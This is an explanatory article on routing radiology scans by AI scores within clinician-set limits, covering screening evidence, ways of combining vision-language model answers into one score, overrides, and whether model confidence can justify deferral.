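# Automatic routing of radiology scans by an aggregated AI score, within limits set by clinicians

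## What automatic routing is and why departments want it

Automatic routing in radiology uses an AI score, rather than a person, to decide how soon a scan reaches a human reader, how many people read it, and whether anyone reads it at all. An AI model scores the images, and software compares the score with limits set by clinicians to send the scan to the front of the queue, the ordinary queue, or straight to a normal report. The model is usually an image classifier, a program trained on large collections of labelled scans to give each examination one score. A newer approach is to ask a language model that can process images a list of clinical questions, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" (a collapsed lung), and combine the answers into a single score. Most of the clinical evidence concerns classifiers. Good results for them are weak evidence about question-based scores, which researchers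 have tried mainly in the laboratory.

### From the scanner to the signed report

When a doctor orders a scan, such as a chest X-ray, the hospital's software sends the patient's details and the requested procedure to the radiology information system, which manages the department's work. *Active Learning of the HL7 Medical Standard*, a paper on the message format hospitals use to send these orders, describes how the system adds the job to a list at the scanner, the operator picks it from the list and takes the image, and the patient's details pass automatically into the image file. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting such images, then reads the scan and writes the report.

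After a scan is taken, it joins a reading worklist until a radiologist reads it. Many departments read scans in order of arrival. If an X-ray showing a collapsed lung arrives after sixty unremarkable ones, the radiologists read those sixty first. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes reading in order of arrival at a Singapore hospital whose radiologists reported 145,063 chest X-rays in a year.

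An AI model can analyse a scan before the radiologist opens it. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a set-up in which the hospital's image archive forwards each finished CT study to a server. The server selects suitable algorithms, then returns marked-up images to the archive and structured results to the report. The radiologist still checks every study, so this is assistance rather than routing. Routing begins when the result also goes to the worklist. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides the workflow into nine stages and places worklist prioritisation sixth, just before image analysis. Automatic routing reverses those two steps, because it needs a first analysis to determine the scan's place in the queue.

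### Three places where a score can intervene

The mildest intervention changes the order in which radiologists read scans. In the Singapore study, the software sorted chest X-rays into four levels: critical for a collapsed lung or free air in the abdomen, urgent for findings such as fluid around the lungs or a nodule, non-urgent for lesser findings, and normal for the rest. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 films in order of arrival and, four weeks later, reported the same films in the AI's order. The mean time from the start of the session to the finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82.

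Reordering cannot explain a drop of that size. The second session also used a tool that drafted the reports, and the time for films at the normal level fell by 89%, even though moving urgent films forward should have increased it. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also warn that they timed the reporting session, not the patient's actual wait.

A score can also reduce the number of people who read a scan. European guidelines recommend that two people read each screening mammogram, as *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* notes, but many countries don't have enough breast radiologists to do this. Software can replace one of the two readers on some examinations. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 280,000 mammography examinations in which the AI counted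 as the second reader only when it agreed with the first human reader. This rule cut second human readings by up to 87% while maintaining overall screening performance.

In the most drastic use, the software treats a low-scoring scan as normal and no radiologist opens it. Vara, a Berlin company, obtained European certification for this use on screening mammograms in September 2026.

These routes differ a good deal in risk. If a score wrongly sends a scan to the back of the queue, a radiologist still reads it, only later. The delay can harm a patient with a collapsed lung, and *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* mentions a simulation in which average waits for critical findings fell, but the longest wait could grow unless the designers added a safeguard. Going from two readers to one removes a second chance to catch an error, but a person still looks at the images. If a scan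 is wrongly cleared, nobody looks at it, and the mistake may be found only when the patient returns with symptoms.

### The pressure behind the idea

The most complete workload figures come from the UK, where every radiology department answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The College puts the shortage of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts that it will reach 40% by 2030. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 12.8. Complex imaging, mainly CT and MRI, grew by 9% in England in the latest year of data, while the UK's consultant workforce grew by 4.3%.

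Patients notice the backlog in reporting. NHS England's target is a verified report within four weeks of every scan. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *NHS spent record £1.4bn on short-term fixes to radiologist shortage*, 940,900 results in England took longer than a month in 2025, down from 994,633 the year before. UK departments spent £362 million in 2025 on outsourcing, overtime and temporary staff to cope with the excess work. The College campaigns for more training posts, and its figure for the shortage of radiologists depends on its own estimate of how many are needed for safe care. The count of late reports comes from NHS England, so it doesn't depend on that estimate.

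Screening gives departments another reason to want routing, because most of the work is confirming that nothing is wrong. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* analysed 122,969 examinations from the Norwegian programme. Radiologists recalled 3.2% of the women for further tests and found cancer in 0.61%, and another 0.17% had a cancer detected between screening rounds. Vara says about 97% of screening mammograms turn out normal, a figure repeated in The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The Norwegian recall rate is consistent with it. In a programme with double reading, two specialists look at nearly all of those normal images. Normal scans make up a smaller share of hospital work. In Singapore, the software rated 39.4% of the chest X-rays as normal.

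In a region with almost no radiologists, the alternative to an automated reading may be a reading by a nurse or a general doctor, or no reading at all. An error rate that a large city hospital would refuse might still be an improvement there. The system can identify scans that need a specialist, but the region also lacks specialists to read them, so someone still has to provide one, perhaps remotely.

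Routing may not relieve the shortage where it is worst. Mammograms and chest X-rays are the usual candidates for clearing, but the growth in UK scanning is in CT and MRI. Most radiologists specialise, so a breast radiologist with spare time cannot readily take over brain scans. Reporting also takes up only 48% of a consultant's time in the Royal College of Radiologists' census, so software that did half of all reporting would free about a quarter of the working week.

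In the UK, 26% of departments already use AI to prioritise images, but only 23% of those say it has reduced their workload. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, gives a reason in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026): detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to check whether each flag is real. His objection applies to tools that add information to a scan somebody reads anyway. It applies less to clearing, which removes the need for anyone to read the scan, and this is also why clearing attracts departments despite its risk.

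### Counting the right and wrong decisions

Suppose a department runs 10,000 scans through a system that either clears a scan or keeps it for a human reader. The numbers below are invented, but the share of scans with disease is close to that in breast screening.

| | Disease present | No disease | All scans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retained for a human reader | 95 | 3,960 | 4,055 |
| Cleared with no human reading | 5 | 5,940 | 5,945 |
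| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all scans that show disease, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of scans showing disease that the system retains, here 95 of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of disease-free scans that it clears, here 5,940 of 9,900, or 60%.

Those last two measures are based on whether the patient has disease, which nobody knows when the score arrives. The next two are based on the decision to clear a scan. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared scans that are free of disease, 5,940 of 5,945, or 99.92%. The false omission rate is the share of cleared scans that do show disease, 5 of 5,945, or about 0.08% (one in 1,189). The caseload reduction, the share of all scans that no longer need a human reader, is 59%.

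With a prevalence of 1%, a department could clear all 10,000 scans unseen and still reach a negative predictive value of 99%, so 99.92% is less impressive than it sounds. A vendor will naturally prefer to quote that figure, though it is equally correct to say that the five missed patients are 5% of everyone who had the disease.

The false omission rate depends heavily on prevalence. If the same system is used at a hospital where 20% of scans show disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it clears 4,900 of 10,000 scans, and 100 of those show disease. The false omission rate rises to 2%, or one in 49.

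Sensitivity and specificity depend on the score limit the department chooses, and each limit gives one pair of values, called an operating point. An early feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, had an AI system score 2,652 mammography examinations from 1 to 10. Treating scores up to 5 as normal would have cut reading by 47% and missed 7% of the true-positive examinations. With a limit of 2, the figures would have been 17% and 1%. About a quarter of the 2,652 examinations showed cancer, far more than in any screening programme, so the study's false omission rate would not hold for ordinary screening.

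The Norwegian analysis used ordinary screening examinations, again with scores from 1 to 10. Clearing scores 1 to 5 would have halved the reading workload and lowered the rate of cancers found at screening from 0.61% to 0.60%. Clearing scores 1 to 9 would have lowered the rate to 0.53%, a loss of about one detected cancer in eight. Both studies used stored images, and no patient's care depended on the scores.

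### Two limits and a list of exceptions

A system that can clear some scans and prioritize others needs two limits. The go limit is the highest aggregated score (a single number for the whole scan) at which the system may handle a scan without a human reader. The no-go limit is the lowest score at which a scan must go to a human reader with priority. Radiologists read scans with scores between the two limits as usual.

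A department might set its go limit at 0.10 and its no-go limit at 0.70 for chest X-rays. A film that scores 0.04 would then leave the queue with a normal report, one that scores 0.35 would keep its place, and one that scores 0.82 would move to the front.

Suppose the aggregated score is the plain average of ten question scores, each a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the model answers yes to one clinical question. If the question about a collapsed lung scores 0.80 and the other nine score 0.01 each, the average is 0.089. That is under the go limit, so the system would clear the scan despite the high score for a collapsed lung. An override prevents this by sending a scan to a human whenever a set condition is met, whatever the aggregated score. A department might write one override for any single alarming answer and another for a blurred or badly positioned image.

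Clinicians choose the limits and can use just one. A department that only wants its queue reordered sets no go limit, so a person still reads every scan. Raising the go limit clears more scans but misses more disease. Lowering the no-go limit catches more urgent cases early, but it also puts more false alarms at the front of the queue. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues warn that too many false alarms may make radiologists less attentive to alerts and could even delay the patients who are truly urgent.

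### How suspicious, and how reliable

The score described so far is a disease score, which measures how likely a scan is to show disease. A system can also route by a confidence score, which measures how much to rely on the model's answer, whatever it is. Deferral means passing a case to a human because the model's answer does not seem reliable enough. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system accepts the model's answer.

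Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a design that uses both ideas. Their system labelled each mammogram normal or suspicious and used two thresholds to indicate how confident the label was. Examinations confidently labelled normal skipped the radiologist. All others, including those labelled normal with less confidence, went to a radiologist who did not see the AI's label. Those confidently labelled suspicious also triggered a safety net in case the radiologist missed a cancer.

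In that design the disease score and the confidence score are closely related, since a mammogram well below or well above the thresholds counts as a confident case. But a disease score can be far from the thresholds even when confidence should be low. For example, a chest X-ray may show an implant of a kind that was absent from the model's training images. The disease score may be 0.03, well under the go limit, although the model has no sound basis for any answer. Routing by the disease score alone would clear the X-ray. A useful confidence score would be low and could override that decision.

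The opposite mistake is to route scans by the model's confidence alone. A model may be very sure that a lung nodule is malignant, and a rule that accepts every confident answer would then keep that patient's scan from the specialist who needs to see it. High confidence can justify skipping the human reader only when the model also classifies the scan as normal.

A confidence score also has to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence turn out right about nine times in ten. *ConfTriage* (2026), a preprint on using language models to judge lung nodules and defer selected cases to specialists, points out that two earlier systems combining images and language reported good accuracy but provided no calibrated confidence and no rule for deferral. One of them had detected nodules with a sensitivity of 0.86. That figure is an average over a whole collection of scans, so a department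 deciding whether to leave a particular scan unread cannot tell from it whether the model got that scan wrong.

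## How answers about a scan become one score

An image classifier outputs a score, but a department that wants to route scans using a vision-language model (a language model that can process images) has to build a score from the model's answers. The wording of the questions, the method for turning each answer into a number, and the rule for combining the numbers can all change which scans a person reads.

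*R.A.I.S.E* (Adendorff, Lourens and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published design, a South African framework that grew out of a two-day event in July 2025. About 70 clinicians, computer scientists and public health specialists considered whether the country's hospitals could use MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model, to report chest X-rays. MedGemma and several other models did poorly on basic tasks with local cases, so the group gave up on full automated diagnosis and proposed a list of narrow questions whose answers add up to a score that can route the scan.

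### Writing the questions

In RAISE, radiologists write the questions and sort them into levels by clinical risk. The first question is what kind of image it is, since a pelvis X-ray needs different questions from a chest X-ray. If the model can't recognise a chest X-ray, the automated process stops and the scan follows the ordinary route. Questions about quality come next, such as whether the exposure is appropriate, and a poor film can go back for a repeat. The later levels move from simple observations, such as fluid around the lung, to signs of active tuberculosis, and finally to whether tuberculosis is the most likely diagnosis. A cautious department can stop at the simple observations and add each further level only after the model has done well on local scans at the level below.

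The wording of a request also affects a model's answer. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave models 320 brain scans that radiologists had reported as normal. With a neutral request, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 avoided asserting significant disease in 87.7% of cases. That fell to 64.1% when the request assumed that disease was present, and to 51.4% when it also named a location. The researchers' own model, trained on examples of correcting a false premise, stayed above 95% throughout.

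Those were free-text answers, so the effect on yes-or-no scores may differ in size. Still, "Is there a pneumothorax?" is a safer question than "How large is the pneumothorax?", which assumes there is one. Some of the sample questions in RAISE make similar assumptions. "Are the opacities diffuse?" assumes that the film shows opacities, and "What is the severity of the pathology?" assumes disease and has no yes-or-no answer.

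A "yes" also has to move the total score in the same direction on every question. It is worrying for "Is there a pneumothorax?" but reassuring for "Is the exposure appropriate?" When a "yes" is reassuring, software can reverse the score by subtracting it from 1. Questions about image quality probably don't belong in the sum, because a blurred film makes the other answers less reliable but isn't a sign of disease.

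### From "yes" and "no" to a number

A language model writes its answer one piece of text at a time, and for each piece it calculates a probability for everything it could write next. If the instruction is to answer in one word, software can read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and calculate

question score p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.60, "no" has 0.20, and other words share the remaining 0.20. The question score is 0.60 divided by the sum of the "yes" and "no" probabilities, which is 0.75. This calculation ignores the other words, so it can hide a refusal. If "yes" had 0.03 and "no" 0.01, the score would also be 0.75, although the model would almost certainly have written something else, perhaps that it could not judge the image. The system should also check the sum and send the scan to a human when it is small.

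RAISE asks the model to write yes or no, a short justification, and a percentage for its confidence in the answer, rather than using these probabilities. Adendorff and colleagues call the percentage provisional because such percentages are often unreliable. The framework multiplies each percentage by a weight from 0 to 1 that the radiologist chose, then adds the results. A scan with a total of 85 or more goes for immediate review, and one with a total of 70 to 84 gets an ordinary reading. Below 70, the department may screen the scan out or give it low priority.

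The published example has three questions. The model is 98% confident about the exposure (weight 0.20), 85% about whether the opacities are diffuse (0.25) and 78% about signs of tuberculosis (0.45). The total is 75.95, which means an ordinary reading. (The paper prints 74.75 because of a slip in the first multiplication.)

Applying this sum literally causes a serious problem. The percentage measures the model's confidence in its answer, not the likelihood of disease, so a confident "no" adds as much as a confident "yes". If a model is 98% sure that the film is well exposed, that the opacities are not diffuse and that there is no tuberculosis, the total is 88.2 and a healthy patient goes to the front of the queue. An unclear film on which the model is only 60% sure of each answer scores 54, so the department could screen it out. Using the probability of "yes" avoids this, because a "no" with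 98% probability becomes a question score of 0.02.

The total also grows with the number of questions. If a radiologist adds a fourth question with a weight of 0.25, every scan's total goes up while the limits stay at 70 and 85. An average avoids this problem but has a worse one.

### Five ways to combine the answers

This example uses two chest X-rays and a list of 20 questions. Scan A has a question score of 0.95 for pneumothorax and 0.02 for each of the other 19 questions. Scan B has a score of 0.07 for each of the 20. In the formulas below, pᵢ is the score for question i.

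| Rule | Formula | Scan A | Scan B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted mean (equal weights) | Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ | 0.067 | 0.070 |
| Maximum | max(p₁, …, p₂₀) | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Noisy-or | 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Logistic model (invented coefficients) | 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + Σ bᵢpᵢ)) | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Own threshold for every question (all 0.10) | clear only if pᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every i | retained | cleared |

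The weighted mean multiplies each question score by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and divides by the total weight. With equal weights, scan A's scores add up to 1.33, and dividing by 20 gives 0.067. Scan B gets 0.070. Scan A, from a patient with a probable collapsed lung, therefore ranks below scan B, for which the model gave no strong answer to any question. The maximum avoids this by using only the highest question score.

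The noisy-or treats each question score as the probability that a finding is present, and calculates the probability that the scan shows at least one finding. It multiplies the probabilities that each finding is absent and subtracts the product from 1. For scan A the product is 0.05 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 0.03, so the score is 0.97. For scan B it is 0.93²⁰, or about 0.23, so the score is 0.77.

A score of 0.77 is sensible for scan B if 7 in 100 scans with an answer of 0.07 really have the finding, and the findings are independent of one another. Scan B would then probably show at least one of them. But a model may return about 0.07 for anything it fails to detect, in which case 0.77 is an artefact of asking 20 questions. Even a scan with 0.02 on every question gets a noisy-or of 0.33.

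A logistic model learns its coefficients from scans whose diagnosis is already known. Each coefficient bᵢ sets how much one question moves the result, and b₀ sets the starting point. The table uses −5 for b₀, 8 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 2 for every other question. Fitting the model can show that a question is useless or that the AI's "yes" to it is unreliable, which clinicians would find hard to predict. Data are scarcest for rare emergencies. If only five training scans show a pneumothorax, the coefficient for that question is close to a guess.

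The last rule clears a scan only if every question's score is at or below that question's own threshold, tᵢ. It does not combine the scores into a single number. If every threshold is 0.10, a human reads scan A and the system clears scan B. If clinicians lowered the pneumothorax threshold to 0.05, a human would read scan B as well.

A department that changes its combining rule has to choose its go and no-go limits again, because the same limits can route a scan differently under another rule. With the go limit of 0.10 and no-go limit of 0.70 from the earlier example, a system using the mean would clear both scans. With the maximum, it would move scan A to the front of the queue and clear scan B. With the noisy-or, it would move both to the front.

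### When the score needs an override

A mean needs an override whenever one dangerous finding cannot raise a scan's score above the go limit by itself, as in the earlier ten-question example. With 20 equally weighted questions, each can add at most 0.05, so even a pneumothorax score of 1.00 can leave a scan below a go limit of 0.10.

Clinicians could give the pneumothorax question more weight. Doubling its weight raises scan A's score to 0.109, just over the go limit. But this only helps while few questions have extra weight, and other dangerous findings on a chest X-ray need it for the same reason a collapsed lung does. If ten of the 20 questions have a weight of 5 and the rest have a weight of 1, scan A's score drops to 0.098 and the system clears it again.

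The maximum and the noisy-or can't hide an alarming answer this way, because neither is ever lower than the highest question score. They still need an override for any finding so dangerous that clinicians want a human to review the scan even at scores below the general go limit. A logistic model needs an override for each emergency that was rare in its training data. Every rule needs an override for a poor image, a wrong image or a refusal to answer, because the question scores then mean little however the software combines them.

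The safest way to clear scans seems to be to give each emergency its own threshold and use the aggregated score for everything else. But a single wrong answer can then keep a normal scan in the human queue, and each added threshold makes this more likely.

### Counting one finding twice

Questions about the lungs overlap, so the software may receive several "yes" answers for one finding. For example, a patch of pneumonia may produce a "yes" to "Is there an opacity?", "Is there consolidation?" (lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air) and "Are there signs of pneumonia?"

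Suppose scan C has such a patch, with a question score of 0.60 for each of those three questions and 0.02 for the other 17. Its mean is 0.107, well above scan A's 0.067, even though the model gives the collapsed lung in scan A a much higher question score. Scan C's mean is higher because three questions on the list cover pneumonia and only one covers pneumothorax. The noisy-or also overstates scan C's score, because it treats the three answers as independent evidence. It gives 0.95, but would give 0.72 if the list had a single question about the patch.

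The maximum stays at 0.60 no matter how many times the list repeats a question. A department that prefers another rule can group the questions by finding, take the highest score in each group, and combine those scores. A logistic model trained on enough scans can learn to divide the weight among overlapping questions.

Overlap also limits how much adding questions is likely to help. Averaging many answers cancels independent errors, but twenty answers from one model about one image are likely to share errors. For example, a skin fold that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung may mislead the model on several questions at once.

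### Mammography scores built from parts

Commercial mammography systems already combine many scores into one, but these are image classifiers' scores for spots or views rather than answers to questions. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* describes one such system, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara. Transpara first looks for suspicious calcium deposits and soft-tissue masses, then classifies each one with a further set of neural networks. It combines the results into an examination score from 1 to 10. The developers calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of screening mammograms fall at each score, which means that a 5 is a position in a ranking, not a 50% chance of cancer.

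The combined score can only be as good as the detection of spots. Among 9,581 Swedish screening examinations in that study, seven of the 68 cancers had scores of 5 or lower. A panel of three breast radiologists judged six of the seven to be clearly visible, and the study found no explanation for why the system had missed them. By contrast, every cancer that appeared mainly as calcium deposits had a high score. The department can't see from a single number per examination that the system is better at one kind of finding than another.

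Lunit's Insight MMG uses the maximum. A mammography examination normally has four images, two of each breast. The version tested in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) gives each image an abnormality score from 0 to 100 and uses the highest as the examination score. It flags examinations at a threshold of 40, which an earlier study had set to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist. If one image scored 90 and the other three scored 5, the examination would score 90 and be flagged, whereas the mean would be about 26, below the threshold.

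### Question-based systems that work from text

Researchers have tested more elaborate ways of combining answers, but mostly on written text, and none of the next four systems reads images. In three of them, a radiologist or another doctor has usually described the scan already, and in the fourth the input is a nurse's note. Because these systems don't have to do the hard work of interpreting an image, their accuracy figures don't show how well the same rules would work on a scan nobody has read.

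*IP-CRR* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2025) chooses its questions one at a time. They come from about 590,000 facts extracted from chest X-ray reports and reduced to 520 representative ones, each of which can serve as a question about a new report. A language model, Flan-T5, answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". The system picks the next question, q, whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis the most, given the answers so far. This expected reduction is the mutual information I(q(X); Y | earlier answers), where X is the report and Y is the diagnosis. A trained classifier updates the probability of disease after each answer, and the process stops at 85% confidence or after 200 questions.

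The system picks questions by how much information they would add, so it is unlikely to pick one that nearly repeats an earlier question. In one example, the system assesses whether the heart is enlarged. The first two answers are "unknown", but the answers to three further questions about the heart's outline raise its confidence that the heart is not enlarged to 99%.

Ge and colleagues measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when true cases rank above the rest. For lung opacity, IP-CRR reached nearly 0.95 with 30 questions and 0.97 with 100. For pneumonia, it reached only 0.47 with all its questions, though Flan-T5 scored just 0.19 when the researchers asked it directly for the diagnosis. Part of the gain over Flan-T5 comes from the classifier, which learned from over 130,000 labelled reports. A conventional text classifier that the researchers had fully retrained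 for the task scored 0.64 on pneumonia, higher than IP-CRR.

*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) is a checklist for telephone triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently a caller needs care. A language model selects one of 314 clinical guidelines and answers its yes-or-no questions from the nurse's note. The guideline orders the questions from the most urgent level of care to the least, and the first "yes" determines what happens to the caller. This resembles taking the maximum with the findings ranked by danger, so reassuring answers can't outweigh an emergency, however many there are.

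On 566 written scenarios, the system chose the right level of care 95% of the time, against 47% for the same language model without the guidelines. It sent 2% of callers to more urgent care than they needed, against 44% for the model alone. These results probably overstate how well the design works, because the team that writes the guidelines also wrote the scenarios, each to test a particular guideline question. ALLMTS also counts anything the note doesn't mention as a "no". That may be reasonable for a tidy note, but a routing system that treated an unanswered question about a collapsed lung as a "no" would be dangerous.

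A guideline's conclusion often depends on several answers together. *Radiology Guideline-Derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (Zhou and Chen, 2026) used a language model to turn guidelines for kidney cysts, ovarian masses and thyroid nodules into graphs of small questions. The graphs can express conditions that require two features together, the absence of a feature, or at least k features from a list. A fast model called Jev answers the questions from a written case description, and ordinary program logic follows those answers through the graph to a risk category or a recommendation. Over 347 cases, accuracy rose from 57.3% when Jev chose the category directly to 90.8% with the graph.

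When GPT-4o answered the questions and the graphs stayed the same, accuracy was 82.7%. The rules were identical, so the gap of eight percentage points comes from the answers. In 11 thyroid cases, Jev treated "ill-defined margins" or "irregular shape" as "irregular margins", which sent the case down a higher-risk branch. A strict rule makes such an error easy to trace but doesn't reduce its effect.

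*RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) comes closest to giving every item its own threshold. It uses four models to label words in chest X-ray reports as anatomy or as findings that are present, absent or uncertain. Each label gets a confidence from 0 to 1. For each type of label, the researchers tried every threshold in steps of 0.01 and kept the lowest one that reached a target accuracy. Depending on the settings, the system labelled 55% to 90% of reports automatically and left the rest to an expert. The automatic labels had match scores of 0.86 to 0.92 against expert labels.

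Here an item passes when confidence is high, whereas in the chest X-ray example an item passes when suspicion is low. The rule for a whole report is also looser than the one in the table above. A sentence passes only if all its labels do, but a report passes if 90% or 95% of its labels do. With 20 items, a 95% rule allows one failure. That may be harmless when labelling text for research, but the same rule would clear the patient in scan A despite the collapsed lung, because 19 of the 20 questions pass.

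### Whether the answers depend on the image

All the combining rules assume that the question scores reflect the scan. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They used 2,548 yes-or-no questions and eight systems: five vision-language models, two language models that received the question without the image, and one image classifier that received no question text.

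Their main test kept the question but replaced the X-ray with another patient's. If the original film showed pneumonia and the replacement did not, a correct "yes" should become a "no". A perfect system would change all its correct answers after this swap. Four systems clearly used the image: the classifier and three vision-language models (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B). Even these left about 40% to 52% of their correct answers unchanged, and the swap made those answers wrong. When the replacement had the same label, so that the correct answer stayed the same, they still changed 18% to 26% of their correct answers.

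The other two vision-language models did worse. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question regardless of the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about as many answers when the label stayed the same as when the label changed. The researchers repeated the test on a second collection of X-rays, and every system fell into the same category as before.

Ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed this. One language model that was given no image scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the models that had one. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, because its answer was "yes" to nearly everything. For questions that require the image, Lotfinia and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing gives 50% on this measure, and the best vision-language model reached 63.4%. In a separate test on 200 cases, two radiologists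 scored 86% and 82%, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%.

An aggregated score is only as good as the answers it combines. If a model responds only to the name of the finding, its question scores are the same for every patient, and so are their mean, maximum and noisy-or. No go limit can separate sick patients from healthy ones in that case.

If a model uses the image for only some findings, part of the aggregated score stays the same whatever the scan shows. The four systems that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation when the label was reversed. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, three of the four changed fewer than 6%. A department could drop such a question from its list, but only if it had tested each question separately.

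The researchers also showed the models the same photograph of a cat in place of every X-ray. Gemma-4-26B mostly declined to answer. When any of the three vision-language models that use the image did answer a question about a finding, it always answered "no". Twenty such answers would probably put the cat's score below the go limit, and the system would report the photograph as a normal chest. This is a practical reason to make "Is this a chest X-ray?" an override rather than one more item in the sum.

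The study covers only eight open-weight systems (ones that anybody can download and run), and the best commercial models may do better. The answers counted as correct come mostly from radiology reports, which contain errors. The swap test counted only changes between "yes" and "no". A question score could rise from 0.05 to 0.40 after a swap while the answer stayed "no", and an aggregated score would reflect that rise. The test may therefore understate how well question scores can rank scans, but finding out by how much would require running it on the scores themselves.

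### No clinical test so far

Nobody appears to have published a clinical test of routing by aggregated question scores. RAISE presents one demonstration case, a chest X-ray from a public collection, with Anthropic's model Claude answering the questions. Claude reported 92% confidence in an abnormal opacity in the upper lobes, which it placed on the right, and 78% in tuberculosis as the most probable diagnosis. The original hospital report described an opacity on the left and raised serious concern about tuberculosis. The radiologist who assessed the film for the paper found only changes from earlier surgery and no tuberculosis. The radiologist accepted Claude's simple observations but rejected its answers at the two higher levels. One case can't establish much about the model either way when the two human readings disagree.

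*Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* reports the nearest thing to a clinical test, a silent trial. For a week in January 2026, two AI systems drafted reports on all 1,155 head and neck CT and MRI studies in one health system, and 155 of the patients had at least one critical finding. A language model compared the drafts with a list of critical findings and flagged any draft that might contain one. Triage was more accurate with the system built on the health system's own scans than with the one built on GPT-5. But the drafts were free text rather than answers to a fixed list of questions, and the final triage decisions came from a panel of clinicians rather than a score.

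## Whether the model's confidence can decide who reads the scan

A model that gets a third of its answers wrong could still save work if the department could tell which ones were wrong. The usual way to try this is a deferral gate, which accepts an answer when the model's confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a clinician. The easiest confidence measure to use is the percentage that a language model writes beside its answer, as in the RAISE framework, because it needs no access to the model's internal workings.

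### Coverage, error and the order of cases

A gate with threshold t has a coverage and an error rate among the answers it accepts:

coverage(t) = answers with confidence ≥ t / all cases

error among accepted answers(t) = wrong answers with confidence ≥ t / answers with confidence ≥ t

Suppose a model answers five cases with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and the first and fourth answers are wrong. A threshold of 0.85 accepts three answers, one of them wrong, so coverage is 60% and the error rate is 33%, the lowest possible at any threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.95 leaves only the first answer, which is wrong, so the error rate rises to 100%.

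This model is also overconfident, since its average confidence is 0.85 and only 60% of its answers are right. Recalibration can correct that by fitting a curve that maps the model's confidences to values closer to its real accuracy. The common methods, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, normally keep the confidences in the same order. The 0.95 might become 0.70 and the 0.75 might become 0.50, but the wrong answer still has the highest confidence. Thresholds can therefore only select the same groups of answers as before, and the best achievable error rate is still 33%.

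*Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) reports that, on medical images, temperature scaling removed most of the overconfidence from one model-reported score but did not change the share of answers a gate could accept at a given error rate. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, 2026) found overconfidence in three model families at sizes from 2 to 38 billion parameters, whatever the prompt, and recommends recalibration as standard practice. That is good advice for any percentage a clinician will see, but to rank cases better, the score needs new information about each case, such as the signals from a hallucination detector that Byun also added.

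### Eight models and 3,888 brain slices

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence can be used to decide when to accept its answer on brain MRI. The test used single slices, 1,206 from 150 patients treated for glioma (a type of brain tumour) and 2,682 from 100 healthy volunteers. Eight open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, answered whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Two of them wrote out their reasoning first. For the patients, the correct answers came from existing outlines of tumour and treatment-related change. A slice counted as positive if the outline covered at least 25 square millimetres, which made 70% of the patients' slices positive.

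The researchers tried every threshold after they knew which answers were right, so these results are the best that any threshold could give on this data. On the patients' slices, no threshold for any model kept a set with an error rate of 5% or less. With 10% errors allowed, Gemma-4-12B kept 24.4% of the slices and every other model kept at most 2.5%. With 20% allowed, Qwen3.6-27B kept 57.8%, Gemma-4-12B kept 48.3%, and the others kept at most 3.4%.

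A gate that allowed 5% errors kept none of the slices when it used Qwen3.6-27B's confidence, and low accuracy only partly explains this. Qwen3.6-27B was the most accurate model on these slices, with 66.3% of its answers right. If its confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the gate could have kept 0.663 / 0.95, or about 70% of the slices, with 5% errors.

The models' confidence was high for nearly everything. MedGemma-4B had an average confidence of 0.95 while missing more than half of the positive slices. The models' sensitivity ranged from 3% to 46% on the smallest lesions, those under one square centimetre. Qwen3.6-27B found nearly twice as many of the largest lesions as of the smallest, but its average confidence only went from 0.95 to 0.96. That number would give a clinician almost no warning about the slices where a miss was most likely.

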